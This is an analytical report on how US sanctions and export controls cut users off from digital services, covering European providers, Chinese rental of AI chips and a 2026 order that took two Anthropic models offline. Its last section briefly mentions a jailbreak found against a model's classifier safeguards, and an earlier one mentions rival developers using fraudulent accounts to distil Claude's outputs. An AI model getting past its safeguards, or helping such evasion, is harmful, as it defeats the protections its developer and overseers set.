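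In *Request to Restore Full GitLab Access for Users in Syria*, a post on GitLab's user forum, someone writing on behalf of Syrian developers complained that they still faced restrictions months after the sanctions had largely ended. Lifting a sanction allows companies to return but does not require them to. Somebody at the company has to notice the change, pay a lawyer to check it and decide that customers in a poor country are worth the effort. Russia is a bigger market, but American providers returning there would also have to win customers back from Yandex and 1C and persuade those customers that Washington would not cut them off again.

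## European providers under American pressure: Telekom Deutschland, ProcoliX and Autistici/Inventati

Customers who fear an American cutoff can try to avoid it by choosing a European provider. But Washington can threaten that provider with secondary sanctions, and few European companies can do without American card networks, dollar payments or American customers. The EU's blocking statute forbids European companies from obeying certain American sanctions. Its most important test in court was a dispute over an Iranian bank's telephone lines.

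### Bank Melli's telephone lines

The Hamburg branch of Bank Melli, which the Iranian state owns, bought its telephone and internet connections from Telekom Deutschland, a subsidiary of Deutsche Telekom, and paid its bills on time. In May 2018 President Trump took the United States out of the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, and on 5 November OFAC put Bank Melli on its sanctions list. Eleven days later Telekom ended all the bank's contracts with immediate effect. It did the same to at least four other companies in Germany with ties to Iran.

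No German or EU law required this. But a few telephone lines in Hamburg were worth almost nothing to Deutsche Telekom compared with its American business. The company earned about half its turnover in the United States, mostly through T-Mobile, which was also waiting for American regulators to approve its merger with a rival, Sprint.

Bank Melli sued, and in late November a Hamburg court ordered Telekom to keep the lines working until the contracts' notice periods ran out. Telekom then sent ordinary termination notices, giving the bank between six weeks and about two years, depending on the contract. The court accepted those notices in its main judgment. Bank Melli appealed, arguing that Telekom was ending the contracts only to comply with American sanctions, and the Hamburg appeal court asked the EU Court of Justice how to interpret the blocking statute.

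### What the blocking statute forbids

The EU adopted the statute, Regulation 2271/96, in November 1996, after the US Congress threatened foreign companies over business with Cuba, Iran and Libya. The statute covers only the foreign laws listed in its annex. In August 2018 the EU added to it the American sanctions on Iran that Trump was restoring, so the statute already covered them when Telekom ended the contracts.

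Article 11 defines who must obey, mainly companies incorporated in the EU and people who live there. That includes the Irish subsidiary of an American cloud company, but not the American parent.

The central ban is in Article 5, which forbids companies covered by Article 11 from complying with a listed law, directly or through a subsidiary, "actively or by deliberate omission". Its second paragraph lets the European Commission authorise a company to comply, fully or partly, if refusing would seriously damage the company's interests or the EU's.

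The remaining articles support the ban. Under Article 2, a company must tell the Commission within 30 days if a listed law affects its economic or financial interests. Article 4 stops European courts from enforcing foreign judgments based on the listed laws. If a person or company loses money because someone applied a listed law, Article 6 lets them recover it from whoever caused the loss. Article 9 leaves the penalties to the member states, and in Germany the maximum fine is €500,000.

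### The judgment of December 2021

The Court of Justice ruled on 21 December 2021, in case C-124/20. It first held that the ban applied even though no American court or agency had ordered Telekom to do anything. Companies usually comply because they fear a penalty, long before US authorities contact them, so a ban limited to formal orders would have prevented very little.

German law normally lets a company end such a contract without giving a reason, and the Court held that the blocking statute does not change this. But a customer cannot read its supplier's internal emails to find out why it lost its service, so the Court shifted the burden of proof. If the available evidence suggests at first sight that the company was complying with a listed law, the company must prove that it was not.

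Telekom had dropped several customers with ties to Iran within days of new American sanctions, which is the kind of evidence that would shift the burden of proof. If a company instead waited a year, raised its prices and then declined to renew, its customer would find it much harder to make even a prima facie case.

Proportionality could still excuse Telekom. Under the German civil code, a termination notice that breaks a statutory ban is normally void, so the supplier must keep providing the service. But the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the freedom to conduct a business, and the Court held that a national judge may cancel the termination only if doing so would not affect the company disproportionately. The judge must weigh the statute's aims against how probable the company's losses are and how large they are likely to be. A company's failure to ask the Commission for permission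 to comply with the US sanctions also counts against it, and Telekom had apparently not asked.

This gives a large company with a big American business a better excuse than a small one that sells only in Germany. It also means the statute protects customers less as Washington's threat becomes more serious.

The Luxembourg judges interpreted the law but left it to the Hamburg appeal court to assess Telekom's likely losses. The longest notice period had run out in January 2021, before they ruled. An organisation that loses its email overnight cannot wait three years for a ruling, although a bank can survive while it looks for another telephone company.

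### ProcoliX and the International Criminal Court

ProcoliX, the Dutch cloud and secure-email supplier, became cautious before the United States sanctioned the International Criminal Court in October 2026. According to the headline summary in CNews on 21 September, the company was giving up its contracts with the court, but the article itself refers to new contracts. Turning those down would be a much smaller step, since ProcoliX could have continued to run whatever the court had already bought.

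CNews, a Russian news outlet, attributes the decision to the threat of secondary sanctions. It took the story from TASS, a Russian state news agency. A statement from ProcoliX would be much better evidence of its motive.

The explanation is plausible, though. Dutch companies had good reason that month to expect sanctions on the whole court, and OFAC had not yet issued the software license that later reduced the risk to European suppliers.

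The blocking statute did not prohibit this, because its annex did not list Executive Order 14203. Even if it had, the court would have struggled to use the statute against a supplier that declined new work. A supplier that does not bid for a contract can say it was short of staff, and there is no dated cancellation letter to use as evidence.

### Washington's case against Autistici/Inventati

Autistici/Inventati, or A/I, became the target itself. The volunteer collective had given activists free email, websites and other online tools from Italy since 2001. It ran about 16,000 mailboxes, 1,500 websites, 5,500 mailing lists and 10,000 blogs, according to EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups.

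On 26 August 2026 OFAC designated A/I under Executive Order 13224, a counter-terrorism order signed after the 11 September 2001 attacks. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Takes Action Against Violent Far-Left Terrorist Networks* accuses the collective of supplying hosting, encrypted email, chat and video conferencing to violent far-left groups. The only user it names is the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), which the United States, Britain and the EU treat as a terrorist organisation. It also argues that A/I served only people and groups that the collective had vetted and considered politically sympathetic.

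The same day, the State Department made broader allegations, linking A/I's services to groups behind railway and energy sabotage in Europe and bombings of crisis pregnancy centres in the United States. It did not accuse the collective of organising any of these attacks, according to The Record's *Italian tech collective Autistici/Inventati shuts down after US terrorist designation*.

A/I denied all the accusations. "Antifascism and anticapitalism are not terrorism," it wrote in a statement reproduced in Fozzie's *U.S. Deptartment of State criminalises Autistici/Inventati (A/I Collective)* (2026). A member told Il Fatto Quotidiano that the collective could not read its users' email because it was all encrypted (*A single signature by Trump can remove you from the internet*, 2026).

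Treasury was right that A/I was not a neutral host, since the collective openly reserved its services for projects that shared its antifascist, antiracist and antisexist principles. But sharing a user's politics does not mean knowing about an attack. Il Sole 24 Ore's *The case of the ‘Autistici/Inventati’ and the US sanctions targeting the infrastructure* makes a stronger objection, that Washington gave the total number of accounts but not how many belonged to people involved in violence. Without that figure, outsiders cannot tell whether A/I was a service for extremists or a service for thousands of activists, which some extremists also used.

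OFAC did not have to settle that point in public. The order allows it to designate, without a trial, anyone who gives technological support to an act of terrorism. If Treasury's reasoning holds, other providers of encrypted email could face the same accusation, although most do not choose customers by their politics.

### How A/I lost its suppliers

Along with the designation, OFAC published *General License No. 36* (2026), which allowed transactions "ordinarily incident and necessary" to winding down business with the collective until 12:01 a.m. on 25 September. Any money due to A/I had to go into a blocked account. Unlike the license for the International Criminal Court's software, this one did not allow suppliers to continue doing business with the collective after the deadline.

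Three suppliers acted within a week:

| Supplier | Country | Date in 2026 | Action | Directly bound by US sanctions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PayPal | United States | 27 August | Suspended the account used for donations | Yes |
| Public Interest Registry | United States | 28 August | Disabled the address autistici.org | Yes |
| Banca Etica | Italy | 1 September | Suspended the bank account | No |

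The registry that runs the master directory of .org addresses did the most visible damage. It put autistici.org on "serverHold", a status that removes an address from that directory. A/I's servers kept running with all their data, but browsers could no longer find them by that name. The collective's blogging platform suffered a cyberattack the same day, according to The Next Web's *Italian hosting collective Autistici/Inventati is shutting down after a US terrorist designation*.

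Of the registry, the payment company and the bank, only the bank is non-American, though The Next Web describes all three that way. The registry and the payment company are American companies with a legal duty to stop serving A/I, so losing them shows how much an Italian provider depended on the United States rather than how Washington frightens foreign companies. A/I told Il Fatto Quotidiano that it had never received an order from an American or Italian authority to take its website down.

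The two American companies still moved faster than they had to. License 36 gave them about 30 days, and the registry could arguably have used part of that time to let A/I direct its users to a new address. Like Adobe in Venezuela, the registry probably saw little reason to take a risk for a customer that brought in hardly any money.

A/I had prepared carefully for a different kind of attack. After Italian police secretly copied one of its servers in 2004, it spread encrypted data across machines in several countries. When Norwegian police copied the disks of another server in 2010, A/I restored the affected services elsewhere within about two hours, according to Sabot Media's *The Server Called Paranoia* (2026), a sympathetic history. Extra servers help when police take one away, but they do not replace a bank account, and users have trouble finding them without a web address.

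The preparation helped somewhat. *Keep the Internet free* (2026), the campaign page of the Autistici/Inventati collective, records that email was working again on 28 August, the day autistici.org disappeared.

### Why an Italian bank complied

Banca Etica, a cooperative bank that lends on ethical principles, suspended the collective's account because of Trump's sanctions, even though it condemned the designation as a political abuse of counter-terrorism law. The bank had held the account since 2018 without any concerns about money laundering.

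Banca Etica (2026) explained that if it kept A/I as a customer, secondary sanctions could cut it off from American intermediaries. Its other 130,000 customers and members would then lose their debit and credit cards and be unable to make payments outside the eurozone. The bank thought this would threaten its survival. It asked Italy's banking associations and finance ministry whether there was a safe way to keep the account open.

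In the worst case, OFAC could have restricted Banca Etica's American accounts. The Treasury's announcement warned that this could happen to a foreign bank that "knowingly conducts or facilitates any significant transaction" for A/I. A volunteer group's hosting bills may not be significant by a bank's standards, and the US government had not publicly singled out Banca Etica. But OFAC decides what counts as significant, and the bank might not have known its decision until its cards stopped working.

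EDRi was more critical, arguing that a European company that gives in to financial pressure without a legal duty to do so has made a choice. Banca Etica did have a choice, but it was choosing on behalf of 130,000 people who had nothing to do with the collective. The bank is more open to criticism for what it did next.

On 4 September the bank told the collective by video call that it would permanently close the account and that the money in it would be unavailable, according to Autistici/Inventati's *Banca etica shuts down A/I funds* (2026). The collective could no longer pay its suppliers. Some of them might have been willing to keep serving it, so the bank's caution could have led A/I to lose services that no sanctions law had affected.

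Other European banks have behaved similarly. Two banks in Germany closed the accounts of Rote Hilfe, a left-wing legal aid group, presumably because of American sanctions on a different organisation (Rudl, 2026, *Internetkollektiv Autistici/Inventati stellt Betrieb ein*). Rote Hilfe was not on the sanctions list itself and has taken the matter to court.

A/I also sued, and on 20 November 2026 a judge in Pisa ordered Banca Etica to restore the account and the money in it immediately. Domani's *Autistici/Inventati vince il ricorso contro Banca Etica* quotes Fausto Gianelli, one of the collective's lawyers, who argued that extraordinary foreign measures with no legal force in Italy cannot take direct effect there. The bank said it would not appeal and would reopen the account, according to Keep the Internet free's *AI ODV wins court case vs Banca Etica* (2026).

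The collective won even though the blocking statute's annex does not list the counter-terrorism order. European customers can therefore sometimes rely on national law where the statute does not help them, much as Nayara relied on its contract with SAP's Indian subsidiary. The ruling may also have suited the bank, which can now tell Washington that a judge left it no choice. OFAC does not have to accept that excuse, but penalising a bank for obeying its own country's courts would cause a bigger quarrel with Italy than the original designation.

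### What happened to the users

The ruling came too late to save the service. The collective had announced on 6 September, eleven days after the designation, that it would close. *A/I Chiude, Restare Umani* (Autistici/Inventati, 2026) gives the danger to users as the main reason, because anyone who dealt with the collective might face legal or financial trouble. The loss of its bank account and domain also contributed to the decision. *A/I closes, US pressure proves too much* (Capocci, 2026) also blames the lack of political support in Italy, where representatives of Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni's party had welcomed the sanctions.

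Nobody had sanctioned the users, but they lost their email and websites. The collective promised instructions for saving mail, blogs and websites, and warned that more addresses could disappear without notice. Anne Roth, a policy adviser in the German parliament, had kept a blog with the collective since 2007. She told The Record that in September she could still read it but could not access the tools for managing it.

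Over the following weeks the volunteers shut down servers across Europe and wiped the disks. Dutch police collected one of the last machines from a data centre in Amsterdam on 13 October after an American request for legal assistance, de Koning (2026) reported for the newspaper NRC in *Amsterdam police seize server belonging to leftist internet service provider A/I*. A police spokesperson said that a copy of the server's contents would go "straight to America". The police did not publicly announce the seizure, according to Gore-Langton (2026) in *Police quietly seize left-wing activist server for US government*.

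A person close to the collective told de Koning that the server was encrypted and held nothing that could harm users. If so, the Americans will get a copy they cannot read. But encryption could not keep the service running, and the sanctions had already closed it.

### Adding the court sanctions to the annex

Supporters of the International Criminal Court have asked the EU to add Executive Order 14203 to the blocking statute's annex. The Commission can do this with a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object, normally within two months. It can take effect sooner if both agree. The Commission adopted the additions on Iran on 6 June 2018, and they took effect on 7 August.

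Quell reported that the Dutch government had raised the idea with the Commission by the time of the October designation. By early December, there was no sign that the Commission had added the order.

If it did, a Dutch bank or German software company would legally need the Commission's permission to drop the court because of the order. The court could ask a national judge to cancel the termination, and the supplier would have to prove its motive if the timing looked suspicious. Nicolas Guillou, the French judge who lost his Amazon and PayPal accounts, could make a similar argument against a European bank. Anyone who lost money from such a cutoff might also claim it back under Article 6.

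American companies' European subsidiaries would be in the strangest position. Executive Order 14203 counts them as US persons, so they must obey it, but EU law would require them to disobey it because they are incorporated in the EU. The October license for enterprise software avoids this conflict for the services it covers, because a subsidiary can keep supplying them without breaking either law. But the general 180-day license expires in April 2027, and subsidiaries would then face the conflict for any services that depend on it.

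The change would have less effect outside the EU. It would not oblige Visa or Amazon's American parent to serve anyone, or bind the British banks that dropped Karim Khan. Britain kept its own version of the blocking statute when it left the EU and would have to amend it separately.

The change also would not have protected A/I, which the United States sanctioned under a different order. Adding that order would be politically harder because the United States also uses it to sanction al-Qaeda and other groups that European governments want to cut off. The Commission would probably have to find a way to exclude only certain designations.

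The statute's purpose is another difficulty, because Article 1 describes protection for people and companies engaged in international trade, capital movements and related business between the EU and other countries. The Italian bank account of an Italian volunteer group fits that description poorly, and an international court's email might too. EDRi wants the EU to extend the protection explicitly to non-profit organisations and to the banks and internet companies they depend on. Banca Etica, along with others, has signed an open letter asking the Italian government and the European Parliament for protection, according to Domani's *Sanzioni Usa, da Banca etica a Mediterranea*.

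### Why companies may still obey Washington

A ban would not remove the threat from Washington, and a host could lose far more by defying Washington than by breaking the ban. Suppose a German host earns €60,000 a year from the court and €20 million from customers who pay with American-network cards. If it sees a 1% chance of losing the card business, its expected loss from keeping the court is €200,000 a year, more than three times what the court pays. Germany could fine the host up to €500,000 for dropping the court, but the host may reasonably doubt that anyone would impose the fine.

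Past enforcement gives it little reason to worry. In November 2018, three months after the EU extended the statute, Swift, the Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks, suspended several Iranian banks, citing the stability of the wider financial system. The Commission expressed regret, but Swift is not known to have paid a fine.

A company can also ask the European Commission for permission to comply with American sanctions. After the United States sanctioned IFIC, a German holding company with Iranian state ownership, the securities depository Clearstream withheld IFIC's dividends. The Commission authorised Clearstream to comply in 2020, without hearing IFIC first. IFIC challenged the decision, but the EU's General Court upheld it in July 2023. A supplier that dropped the International Criminal Court (ICC) could apply for the same kind of permission, and the ICC might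 find out only afterwards.

The blocking statute has worked better when Washington was willing to grant an exemption. In 2007 the Austrian bank BAWAG closed the accounts of about 100 Cubans because an American investment firm was buying it. Austria opened proceedings against the bank under the statute. BAWAG restored the accounts after the American authorities gave it an exemption, and Austria dropped the case.

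## Chinese companies that rent American computing power

Since October 2022 the United States has required a license to sell the most advanced AI chips to China, and in 2023 it extended the requirement to Chinese-owned companies in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allowed case-by-case review of license applications for some slightly older chips, but the best ones remain off limits. Chinese developers can still rent time on those chips in the United States or in a country such as Malaysia. Developers who do so would lose the machines that train their models if the provider cut them off, but for years no American rule generally required providers to do that.

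### Why renting was not an export

An engineer in Shanghai can run work on a chip in Virginia and receive the results without the chip being moved. The Commerce Department considered arrangements like this in three advisory opinions, which are letters that answer one company's question and that other companies then rely on.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) told a company that asked about renting out computing capacity that this was a service, which its regulations did not cover as long as the provider sent no controlled software or technology abroad. Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011) noted that, as a result, only the customer could be the exporter. The blog found this reasoning slightly at odds with the usual approach.

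The Bureau of Industry and Security's second opinion, "Cloud Computing and Deemed Exports", followed in January 2011. It said that a cloud provider did not need a deemed export license for foreign administrators who might see a customer's controlled files, because the provider was not the exporter of those files. In the third, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2014) considered online shops whose customers run a program in the cloud without downloading it, and again found no export. In the view of the trade lawyer DeButts (2014), the three letters together explained how a provider could serve foreigners without a license.

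None of the letters was written with AI training in mind. But once Washington restricted the chips, the letters meant that a Chinese company needed a license to buy a processor but usually not to rent one. A provider still could not, for example, serve a company on OFAC's sanctions list or knowingly help anyone build weapons of mass destruction.

### Rentals on record

Few rentals become public, because neither side gains by announcing them. Some small ones appear in Chinese procurement documents. In August 2024 Reuters found at least 11 state-linked Chinese organisations that had sought restricted American chips or AI models through cloud services. Shenzhen University had spent 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) through an intermediary on an Amazon cloud account with access to Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips. Amazon said it complied with US law, which was probably true under the advisory opinions.

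In November 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported a far larger deal. Indosat, an Indonesian telecommunications company, had bought 32 racks of Nvidia servers containing about 2,300 Blackwell chips for roughly $100 million. Its customer for them was INF Tech, an AI company in Shanghai. The chips went to Indonesia, and sending them there did not require a license at the time.

Megaspeed International, a Singapore company, rents computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia. The authorities also suspect it of diverting the chips themselves to China, which would have been illegal all along. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), an AP story, the Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. The next month Nvidia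 put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. Megaspeed could no longer get chips from Nvidia, but it could still rent out those it already had.

The affair reached Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in November 2026. The Information published *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* alongside a claim that his ties to Megaspeed's former head, Alice Huang, had enabled more than $7 billion of chip sales to China. No comparable total exists for rented computing. Jensen Huang resigned, but Nvidia had reinstated him by the end of the month, when Dille (2026) reported in *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs* that he was about to testify before Congress.

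### Early attempts to close the gap

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers identify their foreign customers, much as banks do. Providers and their foreign resellers would have had to collect names, addresses and payment details, and to report any foreigner training a large AI model that could be used for cyberattacks. The proposal would also have let Commerce restrict accounts in particular countries. There is no sign that the proposal became binding. In June 2026 two members of Congress introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let providers report suspected misuse voluntarily, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026), a story from the Indian news agency IANS. Much of that bill would be unnecessary if providers already had a general duty to report.

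The Biden administration tried a broader method in its last week. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips that favored close allies and put limits on most other countries. It also controlled the weights, or learned parameters, of the most powerful closed-weight models.

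Under the control on weights, an American cloud provider could be liable for helping if a foreign customer trained a controlled model on its servers and sent the weights home without a license. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) advised providers to ask whether the customer planned to export the model. Providers never had to, because in May 2025, days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Chipmakers and allied governments had strongly objected to it.

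Commerce warned in guidance the same month that access to advanced chips for training AI could require a license if it might support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence in China and similar countries. The law firm Baker McKenzie describes this as an exception to Commerce's general practice of not restricting remote access. The guidance gave providers reason to refuse a laboratory linked to the Chinese army, but did not clearly require them to refuse a company building a shopping assistant, even if the laboratory could later use the company's model too.

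### The rule of November 2026

On 19 November 2026, a much stricter Commerce rule took effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) acknowledges that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and told Commerce to issue it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had just accused Commerce of acting too late on Megaspeed. ABC News reported that President Trump suggested Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China.

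Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), anyone exporting or transferring advanced chips needs a license if they know a data centre will use them to supply a "significant volume" of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The embargoed countries include China, Russia, Iran and Cuba. The rule attaches this condition to the chips and does not declare that renting is an export. Commerce decides license applications case by case.

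A change of use after delivery also counts as a transfer. If a Malaysian data centre bought its chips to serve local banks and then takes on a large customer from Shanghai, it needs a license, even though no chip has moved. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, concludes that this considerably narrows the old advisory opinions without entirely overturning them. A data centre could still argue in court that signing a new customer is not a transfer. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, calls Commerce's position on past rentals "significant but contestable".

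The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. An Nvidia H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers:

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 units per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell chips, each more than twice as fast, would total about seven times the limit. Shenzhen University's $28,000 account would fall far below it. An operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting a big customer across several sites, because the rule adds together data centres that are networked to work as one.

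A data centre just below the limit is still useful. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model in 2024 took about 2.8 million hours of chip time on Nvidia's H800, which calculates as fast as the H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly. The same training would take about five months on 760 chips, so the rule would not prevent a company willing to wait that long from training a model of V3's size. However, the best models of late 2026 need far more computing.

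The rule also requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which Commerce considers likely routes for diversion. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the seller reports the shipments. This exemption favours American cloud providers in Southeast Asia over local ones, and American providers are the ones Washington can most easily order to drop a customer.

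Data centres already supplying Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". This threat is serious for an operator that plans to buy the next generation of chips. It is weaker for one that already has all the chips it wants, because Washington cannot switch off a server in Johor that a Malaysian company owns.

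Some Chinese business will continue because the rule exempts the recommendation systems that social media companies and online shops use to choose what each user sees. But the operator may struggle to check that a customer who rents chips to recommend videos is not also using them to train a language model.

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the rule in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced* (2026). But the loophole seems to remain open for Chinese companies that rent chips inside the United States, because the rule depends on someone exporting a chip or transferring it within a foreign country.

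### The Remote Access Security Act

A bill before Congress would let the Commerce Department regulate remote access to chips under the Export Control Reform Act, wherever the chips are. "You can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either," Representative Bill Huizenga told the House, according to the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* applies to access by "a foreign person" and lists no countries, so it would reach further than its supporters suggested. Representative Michael Baumgartner told the House that it covered people from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China, including Hong Kong and Macau. Under the bill's text, Commerce could also regulate a French hospital's use of an American server if the Secretary determined that such use "could pose a serious risk" to US national security or foreign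 policy. Commerce would have to keep two congressional committees informed but would not need their approval.

The House passed an earlier version of the Remote Access Security Act in September 2024, according to Akin Gump's *Remote Access Bill Passes House* (2024), but it did not become law. The House passed the new version on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22 and sent it to the Senate Banking Committee, according to The Lobby's bill tracker, *Remote Access Security Act*. By early December there was no sign that the Senate had voted on it. Baker McKenzie thought the Senate might pass it by unanimous consent, a quick procedure that any one senator can block. If the Senate does not pass the bill before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next one.

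Until then, the bill may weaken Commerce's case in court. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) argues that Congress would hardly be considering a new power over remote access if Commerce already had it. Commerce nevertheless assumed it had such a power in its June 2026 letter to Anthropic, which treated online access to a model as an export. The government can reply that Congress sometimes passes a law to remove doubt, and that one chamber's vote does not determine what an older statute means. That reply has some force, but the government would have more trouble explaining three published opinions that contradict its position.

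### Anthropic's ownership rule

Anthropic had already gone further than any sanction or export control required. It had never offered its Claude models in China, but subsidiaries of Chinese companies could sign up from places such as Singapore. On 5 September 2025 it changed its terms to exclude any organisation more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in a country it does not serve. Anthropic argued that Beijing could force such companies to share data or help its intelligence services, and that the companies could use Claude to improve competing models.

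The test resembles OFAC's 50 percent rule, except that it applies to owners based in China whether or not they are on a sanctions list. A customer that lost access to Claude this way had no designation to challenge and no license to apply for, and could only ask Anthropic to reconsider. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the change would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Unlike Adobe in Venezuela, Anthropic gave up substantial revenue for a policy it believed in, although weakening Chinese competitors was also in its commercial interest.

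Trae, a coding tool from a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese company ByteDance, lost access to Claude that November. Anthropic had more trouble keeping out other users. In February 2026 it reported that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, to train their own models on its answers.

### How much Chinese AI a cutoff could reach

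Chinese companies that train their models abroad are the most exposed to a cutoff. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest models in Southeast Asian data centres. It had reported in January that ByteDance planned to spend about $12 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, more than half of it outside China, although ByteDance disputed that report. If these reports are roughly right, losing foreign data centres would seriously delay ByteDance's next large models, because it could not quickly find as many good chips in China.

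DeepSeek is much less exposed to a cloud cutoff. It trained V3 on 2,048 chips that it had bought before Washington restricted them, so no cloud provider could have stopped it. Other Chinese developers use Huawei chips or smuggled Nvidia chips. These companies still want American hardware, but an order to American cloud companies would not take away the chips they already have.

A cutoff would also not affect the many models whose weights Alibaba and DeepSeek have already published. Nobody outside these companies knows what share of Chinese AI training uses rented American chips. A cutoff could probably slow several of the largest developers for a year or more, but it could not stop Chinese AI development. It would also give those developers a strong reason to buy chips from Huawei.

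## The order that took two Anthropic models offline, June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreigners access to its two newest AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. That evening Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, and they stayed off for 18 days. This is the closest thing so far to a test of whether a US order can stop an AI system worldwide. The department used export controls rather than sanctions, and it sent the order to the models' developer rather than to a cloud provider.

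Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both models run on the same underlying system but have different safeguards. The system is unusually good at finding and exploiting security holes in software. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations in Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and repairing such holes. In Fable 5, the version for the general public, automated filters called classifiers checked conversations and sent seemingly dangerous requests to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model.

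Anthropic and the Trump administration were already on bad terms. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and in March the Pentagon declared it a supply-chain risk, which Anthropic challenged in court. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes a second quarrel, over Project Glasswing. Officials had approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad, and Anthropic then added about 50 more. One was reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Press reports named SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for the suspicion. A source close to Anthropic said that several weeks earlier Anthropic had quickly cut off a telecommunications company at the government's request. If so, Washington had already ended one customer's access to Mythos without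 a formal order.

### From the launch to the shutdown

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June. It had told the government the date several times and heard no objection, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, then found a "jailbreak", a way past Fable's safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic about it. On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the problem during a White House call about something else, and officials referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies also contacted officials.

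Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m. Eastern Time, according to an Anthropic source, they gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic did not do so. Its *Statement on the US government directive* records that the formal letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. By Axios' timeline, the deadline had passed almost three hours earlier, though some later accounts attach it to the letter.

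Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter, an is-informed letter of the kind his department had used to stop chip sales to China. Its main demand was that, until further notice, Anthropic get a license to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company disobeyed.

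The best record of the shutdown comes from Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI. Willison (2026) could still use Fable at 9:01 p.m. and ran a script that sent it a greeting about once a minute. The model responded just before 9:58 and failed to respond at 9:59, four hours and 38 minutes after the letter arrived. Withdrawing access to a model takes seconds, so Anthropic probably spent most of that time reading the letter, arguing with officials and warning the companies that resold its models.

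Anthropic had refused the same demand when officials telephoned that afternoon. It complied once the demand came with a legal basis and a threat of prosecution, although it still thought the government was wrong.

### Why Americans lost access too

Commerce had not banned Americans from using either model. But export law treats almost anyone who isn't a US citizen or lawful permanent resident as a foreign person, even inside the United States. An IP address can show that a user is in Chicago, but not that she is a French engineer on a work visa. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, and the order took effect immediately.

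GitHub had an easier task in Iran and Crimea, because those sanctions depended on where people lived, so it could ignore their nationality. Anthropic could not have complied by blocking foreign internet addresses. If it had kept Fable running for an American company with 1,000 employees, 50 of them foreign nationals, it would have risked an unlicensed export each time one of the 50 used the model. The employer could perhaps have locked those people out, but only after checking every employee's nationality.

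The ban also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. Some of them presumably worked on the safeguards that the government wanted fixed.

Cutting off millions of Americans whom the order did not cover looks like over-compliance, but Anthropic had a much better excuse than Adobe had in Venezuela. Adobe chose not to separate out the customers it could legally serve there, who were the majority, while Anthropic had no way to separate its users that evening. The full shutdown also extended the order's effects to American customers, which probably strengthened Anthropic's bargaining position, though there is no sign that it had a practical alternative.

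### Amazon and the other resellers

Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sold access to Fable through their clouds. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, had offered it through a global address that customers could use instead of choosing one region. Commerce sent its letter to Anthropic, which then had to get the models removed from other companies' services.

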